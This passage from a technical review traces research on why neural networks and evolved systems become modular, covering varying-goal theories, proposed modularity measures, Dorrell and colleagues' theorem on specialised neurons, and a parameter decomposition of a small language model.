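The review also covered the theory that selection favours modularity directly, because some tasks are almost impossible without it. It described an experiment from 2000 in which a network had to make two separate classifications. Such networks tend to form useless connections between the two tasks that are hard to unlearn. A network with separate parts avoids the problem, but the team objected that the researchers had chosen this design themselves, so the experiment didn't explain how evolution would find it.

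A reader of the review defended a version of this theory with an example from chemistry. An engineer might manage to make two chemicals at once in a single well-mixed tank, but would want more tanks to make eleven, because each reaction works best at its own acidity and salinity. The reader thought a cell is much like this tank. A stomach cell needs a steady potassium level to make acid, while a neuron's potassium level has to fall and recover whenever it fires, so one cell could not do both jobs well.

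Bushnaq replied that a cell with both jobs might use some other way of signalling. He was wary of the intuition that one system can't do everything at once, because small neural networks connect everything to everything else and still score well. But the tank argument only requires that doing both jobs involves a trade-off, not that it is impossible. The comparison with neural networks is also weak, because every process in a cell shares the same fluid, whereas each connection in a neural network has its own strength. The argument may therefore hold for cells but have little bearing on trained networks.

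The reader also distinguished specialisation (what a part does) from modularity (how parts connect). Organs might be compact only because food, blood and signals have to travel through space. With teleportation, heart cells could be scattered around the body and still specialise in pumping blood. Bushnaq accepted that physical distance was one reason for modularity, but pointed out that some designs on computers are modular even though distance carries no penalty there.

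### Faster learning and noise

One objection to Simon's suggestion that divisible tasks are easier to learn in parts was that the optimiser receives only the total score. Another discussion led the team to a related idea, that a modular organism might evolve faster and so reach a good solution first, even if it has no advantage once fully evolved. Clune and colleagues' results fit this idea. They needed 110 runs with a connection cost to get 50 perfect networks for "left and right", and 320 runs without one. As with the adaptation speeds, though, having fewer connections could explain part of the difference.

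A later reader proposed that noise inside a network favours modular solutions, which divide the problem into parts. The proposal built on the team's suspicion that these solutions are broader, and so more tolerant of small changes. The same effect could occur within each part as well as in the network as a whole. Researchers simulating evolution had already considered noise in connection strengths as a possible cause of modularity. The reader's proposal depended on modular solutions being broader, which the team had not yet measured when it published the post.

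## Measuring and explaining modularity, June 2022 to 2026

By June 2022 the team had more theories than results. Only one member was coding experiments, so the team published a list of ten and asked readers to run them. One was the logic-gate replication the team had put off. Kashtan still had the code from 2005 and seemed happy to give it to anyone who asked.

Another experiment was a test of RMVG, the scheme in which goals share subtasks but never repeat. A network would look at two handwritten digits, M₁ and M₂, and output a × M₁ + b × M₂. The experimenter would occasionally change a and b without telling the network the new values. For a 3 and a 5, the right answer is 8 when a and b are both 1, but 1 when a is 2 and b is −1. The retina task has a limited number of goals, but this task has no limit because a and b can be any numbers.

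There is a catch in this design. A network that stores each digit in its own neuron has to change only two weights at each switch, but so does a network that stores the sum of the digits in one neuron and their difference in another, because

a × M₁ + b × M₂ = ((a + b)/2) × (M₁ + M₂) + ((a − b)/2) × (M₁ − M₂)

Varying a and b therefore favours networks in which both digits are easy to recover, but these networks need not have a neuron for each digit. The earlier layers, which recognise the digits, might still separate.

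Other researchers have since done work close to some of the team's suggestions. The team wanted to know what connection costs do in larger networks, and *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes agents trained by trial and error on small navigation tasks at a range of connection costs. As the cost rose, separate modules appeared for moving along the two axes. At much higher costs, the agents used only information about the goal, and eventually their performance collapsed. Wentworth had worried about this kind of balance. The team also suspected that noise favours modules, and *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that a training penalty modelled on noise produced modular connections.

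### Measures that disagree

All of these experiments need a measure of modularity, and the team's candidates produced very different results. One was based on the size of a connection's weights, and another on how much a neuron's output changes when its input changes. On the same network, there might be statistically significant modularity by one measure and none by the other. One possible reason is that a large weight leading into a neuron that never switches on counts fully by size but has no effect on what the network does.

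Published findings had the same problem. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) covers small image-recognition networks whose training ended with a phase that removes weak connections. These networks were often more modular than about 99.7% of random networks with the same sparsity and distribution of weights. But according to a footnote in the team's list, Daniel Filan, one of the researchers, and his colleagues found no modularity beyond chance when they repeated their experiments with a different measure.

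In July 2022 the team proposed a measure of its own. Ordinary mutual information can't distinguish two parts that communicate from two parts that receive the same input. The team's solution was to intervene. A researcher runs the network normally and records how often part B takes each value b and part C takes each value c. The researcher then runs it again while setting B by hand, with the same frequencies as before but with no regard to the input, and watches how C responds. The information that B sends to C is

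Σ P(b) × P(c | do(b)) × log₂( P(c | do(b)) / P(c) )

where the sum runs over all values of b and c, and P(c | do(b)) is the probability of c when the researcher sets B to b.

Suppose the input is a coin flip, 0 or 1, and B and C each copy it with no connection between them. They always agree, so their mutual information is one bit. When the researcher sets B at random, C still copies the coin, so P(c | do(b)) is 1/2, the same as P(c), and the new measure is zero. If C copies B instead, P(c | do(b)) is 1 whenever c equals b, and the measure is log₂(1 / 0.5), or one bit. Mutual information is one bit in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart, but the new measure can, as the team wanted.

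The team had no proof that the formula was right and had tried it only on a thought experiment with coins. The formula fails if the example is changed slightly so that C is 1 when B and the coin differ, and 0 otherwise. In normal running, B always matches the coin, so C is always 0. When the researcher sets B at random, C is 1 half the time, and the formula divides by a P(c) of zero. Using C's frequencies during the interventions instead avoids the division by zero, but the formula then gives zero bits, even though C depends on B.

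The main objection in the comments was more practical. A reader pointed out that it is hard to estimate a probability distribution over the activity of many neurons. A member of the team replied that they would not need to estimate it, because they would count how often each value occurred in the training data. This works for single neurons, but the team planned to sort each neuron's activity into about ten levels, which gives a module of ten neurons 10¹⁰ possible patterns. A training set of 60,000 images can produce only a tiny fraction of them, so the interventions would keep creating patterns with a recorded frequency of zero.

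To turn this formula into a modularity score, the team suggested dividing the network into two parts in every possible way, measuring the flow of information between the parts each time, and comparing the average flow with the smallest. Even a network of 20 neurons can be divided in 524,287 ways, so in practice the team would have had to sample the divisions.

By then the team also doubted that modules should consist of neurons. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which suggests that a network's natural parts may be combinations of neurons. For example, in the network that stores the sum and difference of two digits, both neurons respond to both digits, but adding their values gives twice the first digit and subtracting them gives twice the second.

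Larger networks can look like this too. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) compares networks trained on 11 tasks modelled on psychology experiments, using two rules for turning a neuron's input into its output. Under the "softplus" rule, which never gives a negative output, the networks were modular even neuron by neuron. Under the "tanh" rule, which can give negative outputs, only 30% of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks being compared. But combinations of neurons in the same tanh networks separated clearly, with some mattering for one task and some for the other. A search over combinations has more ways to find a division than a search over single neurons, so it needs an even more careful comparison with chance.

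### Broad optima and independent features

In June the team had also reported an early sign that modular solutions are broader, writing that this "seems to hold up" in simple networks trained on the retina task, though the post gave no figures. In August 2022 it published the result that, for a network trained to perfect loss, the broadness of the optimum depends on the number and size of the network's independent features. A feature here is a quantity that the network computes from its input.

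For example, suppose a network outputs px + qx², and it has learned the right values of p and q for the inputs −1, 0 and 1. If p then changes by u and q by v, the squared error over the three inputs rises by

2u² + 2v²

Any change therefore makes the network worse. Now suppose that the output is px + 2qx. The same changes raise the error by

2(u + 2v)²

which is zero whenever u = −2v. This network has a whole line of perfect solutions, because its two features, x and 2x, are really one. The features x and x² are independent in the sense that their product adds up to zero over the training data.

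The network with two independent features has the narrower optimum, which doesn't support the idea that modular networks have broad optima because their modules are separate. The correction to Wentworth's calculus doesn't support it either. Modular networks could still have broader optima for another reason. The team noted that a network tends to have fewer independent features when it discards information about its input, and a module that passes on only a few numbers discards a lot. Someone would have to count the independent features in modular and non-modular networks to find out whether this explains the retina result.

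A reader objected that the derivation treats the network as having a single output. With several outputs, the loss can couple them, and the formula is then no longer as simple. A member of the team asked whether any loss function used in practice couples outputs. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, does so. Language models also don't reach perfect loss, so the result can't apply to them directly.

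### An exact condition for specialised neurons

The clearest later answer to when networks become modular came from neuroscience. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) proved an exact condition for modularity in a simple kind of network. The network encodes a few variables, such as an animal's position and the location of a reward, in neurons from which it can reconstruct them perfectly. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant, and can't be negative. The theorem concerns the network that meets these requirements with the least energy, measured by the squares of its activities and weights.

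Here, "modular" means that each neuron depends on at most one variable, regardless of its connections. This is a narrower meaning than in the rest of the debate.

In a simple example, two variables each take the values −1, 0 and 1, with all nine combinations equally common. A neuron that adds them can receive a total as low as −2, so it needs a constant of 2 to avoid negative activity. Two neurons that store one variable each need a constant of only 1. The other energy terms cancel in this case, leaving 2² = 4 for the mixed neuron and 1² + 1² = 2 for the separate ones, so the separate neurons use less energy.

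Now remove the combination in which both variables are −1. The lowest total is −1, the mixed neuron needs a constant of only 1, and mixing wins by 1 to 2. That is slightly too simple, since removing a combination also shifts the averages and makes the variables a little correlated. For two variables, the full condition for a modular optimum is

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂c > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

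for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. Here s₁ and s₂ are the variables measured from their averages, c is the average of their product, and each variable's sign is chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. With all nine combinations, the condition always holds. With the corner missing, equal weights give about 1.28 on the left and 1.53 on the right, so the best network mixes the variables. Removing the combination (0, 0) instead would leave it modular.

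The best network's modularity therefore depends mainly on whether the extreme values of the variables occur together. If every combination of extremes is present, the best network is modular even when the variables are correlated. Dorrell and colleagues confirmed in simulation that removing a single data point can stop the best network from being modular.

They also trained nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. In one task, a network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. With non-negative activity and a penalty on energy, the network used different neurons for the two answers, but without these constraints it did not. Removing extreme combinations from the training data made neurons mix the two answers. In a second task, reproducing the input variables, removing central data reduced the separation much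 less than removing the corners.

A third test used simulated animals that kept track of their position and their distance from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was always in one of two places. The networks kept position and reward in separate neurons until every room had fixed reward sites. This matches two studies of real animals, in which brain cells that track position came to reflect reward as well only when the possible reward sites were fixed.

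A few random rooms are enough to keep a network modular because the theory requires perfect reconstruction, so even very rare combinations matter. When the researchers allowed some error, the best network ignored very improbable combinations.

### Does this count as a selection theorem?

The theorem of Dorrell and colleagues has much of the form Wentworth wanted. The selection criterion is minimum energy, the resulting property is one variable per neuron, and the condition on the data is both necessary and sufficient. The theorem also makes Wentworth's idea that a system's modularity matches its environment's much more precise, at least for this kind of network.

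But the network only stores variables and is not an agent. Its goal never changes, so the theorem can't show whether varying goals produce modules. The theorem also describes the best possible network, while a selection theorem should ideally cover the networks that evolution or training will find. The pressure towards modularity comes from saving energy, which makes the theorem closer to the work on connection costs than to Kashtan and Alon's work.

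Nayebi did prove a theorem about agents, with a corollary on what he calls "informational modularity". His agents bet on what will happen next. Sometimes two different histories lead to the same current view but call for opposite bets, as when an agent faces a closed door that it has seen someone lock, or has seen someone unlock. An agent whose memory merges the two histories must lose some of these bets. If the questions come in separate blocks, say one about doors and one about batteries, the rate of such mergers within block i is at most

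2δ / (pᵢ × c)

where δ is the agent's average shortfall from the best possible score, pᵢ is the share of questions in that block, and c depends on how clear-cut the bets are. For an agent that falls short by 1%, with half the questions in each block and bets that are at least 75% certain, the limit is 6%.

This shows that a capable agent must remember what each block of questions requires, but not that it keeps the answers in different places. A single memory cell that takes the values 0 to 3 could record both whether the door is locked and whether the battery is charged, and it would satisfy the theorem.

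### Varying goals in networks trained by gradient descent

There seems to be no published test of RMVG, on the digit task or any other. The nearest experiment varies the task but doesn't draw a new random goal each time. In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, Sandbrink and Bauer (2024) used gradient descent to train a network whose weights come in groups, each with a "gate" that turns its contribution up or down. The gates learned faster than the weights and were kept between zero and an upper limit. As the tasks switched, the groups of weights specialised in particular tasks or subtasks, and the gates came to select the right groups. The researchers extended the finding to a nonlinear network that switched between two tasks.

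This is encouraging for the theory of varying goals, since Kashtan and Alon's evidence came from a genetic algorithm. But the gates gave the network a built-in way to keep its modules apart. Confirming the theory would require modules to appear in a network without such help.

Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that Kashtan and Alon's finding may explain why networks trained on several tasks often become modular. That seems doubtful when the network's input identifies the current task, as it often does in modular designs. One set of parameters can then serve every task, without changing when the task does. Such training has more in common with Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's gene networks, where one genome had to produce two patterns.

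### Taking a language model apart

Bushnaq later looked for the parts of trained networks directly. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They took 24 of its weight matrices, the tables of numbers that hold most of its connection strengths, and wrote each as a sum of very simple matrices, which they call subcomponents.

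For each piece of text, a second network predicts which subcomponents the model needs. The researchers then switch off the others, wholly or partly, and check that the model's output stays nearly the same. An earlier version of the method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), switched off random combinations. The new one also searches for the combinations that change the output most. This makes the test stricter, because two subcomponents that cancel each other out can look useless when both are off, even though removing either one alone would change the output.

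The method produced 38,912 subcomponents, of which the model used 9,972. At any one position in a text, it needed about 205 of those 9,972, or 2.1%. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a network could not be decomposed this way unless it were modular, meaning that it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs.

The 2.1% is partly due to the method, which rewards decompositions that use few pieces at a time. It also doesn't measure how strongly the pieces interact, so it can't replace a modularity score. And the decomposition is far from complete. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents the method marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A short search for damaging combinations changed the output moderately, but a search eight times as long changed it about thirty times as much.

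Many of the individual pieces still had a role that people could recognise. Those in the model's attention layers, which move information between words, often spanned several of the units the designers had built in. The researchers also edited the parameters by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and this worked as they expected. In 2022 the team had hoped to edit an agent's goals in a similar way, but that would first require finding a part of the network that contains them.
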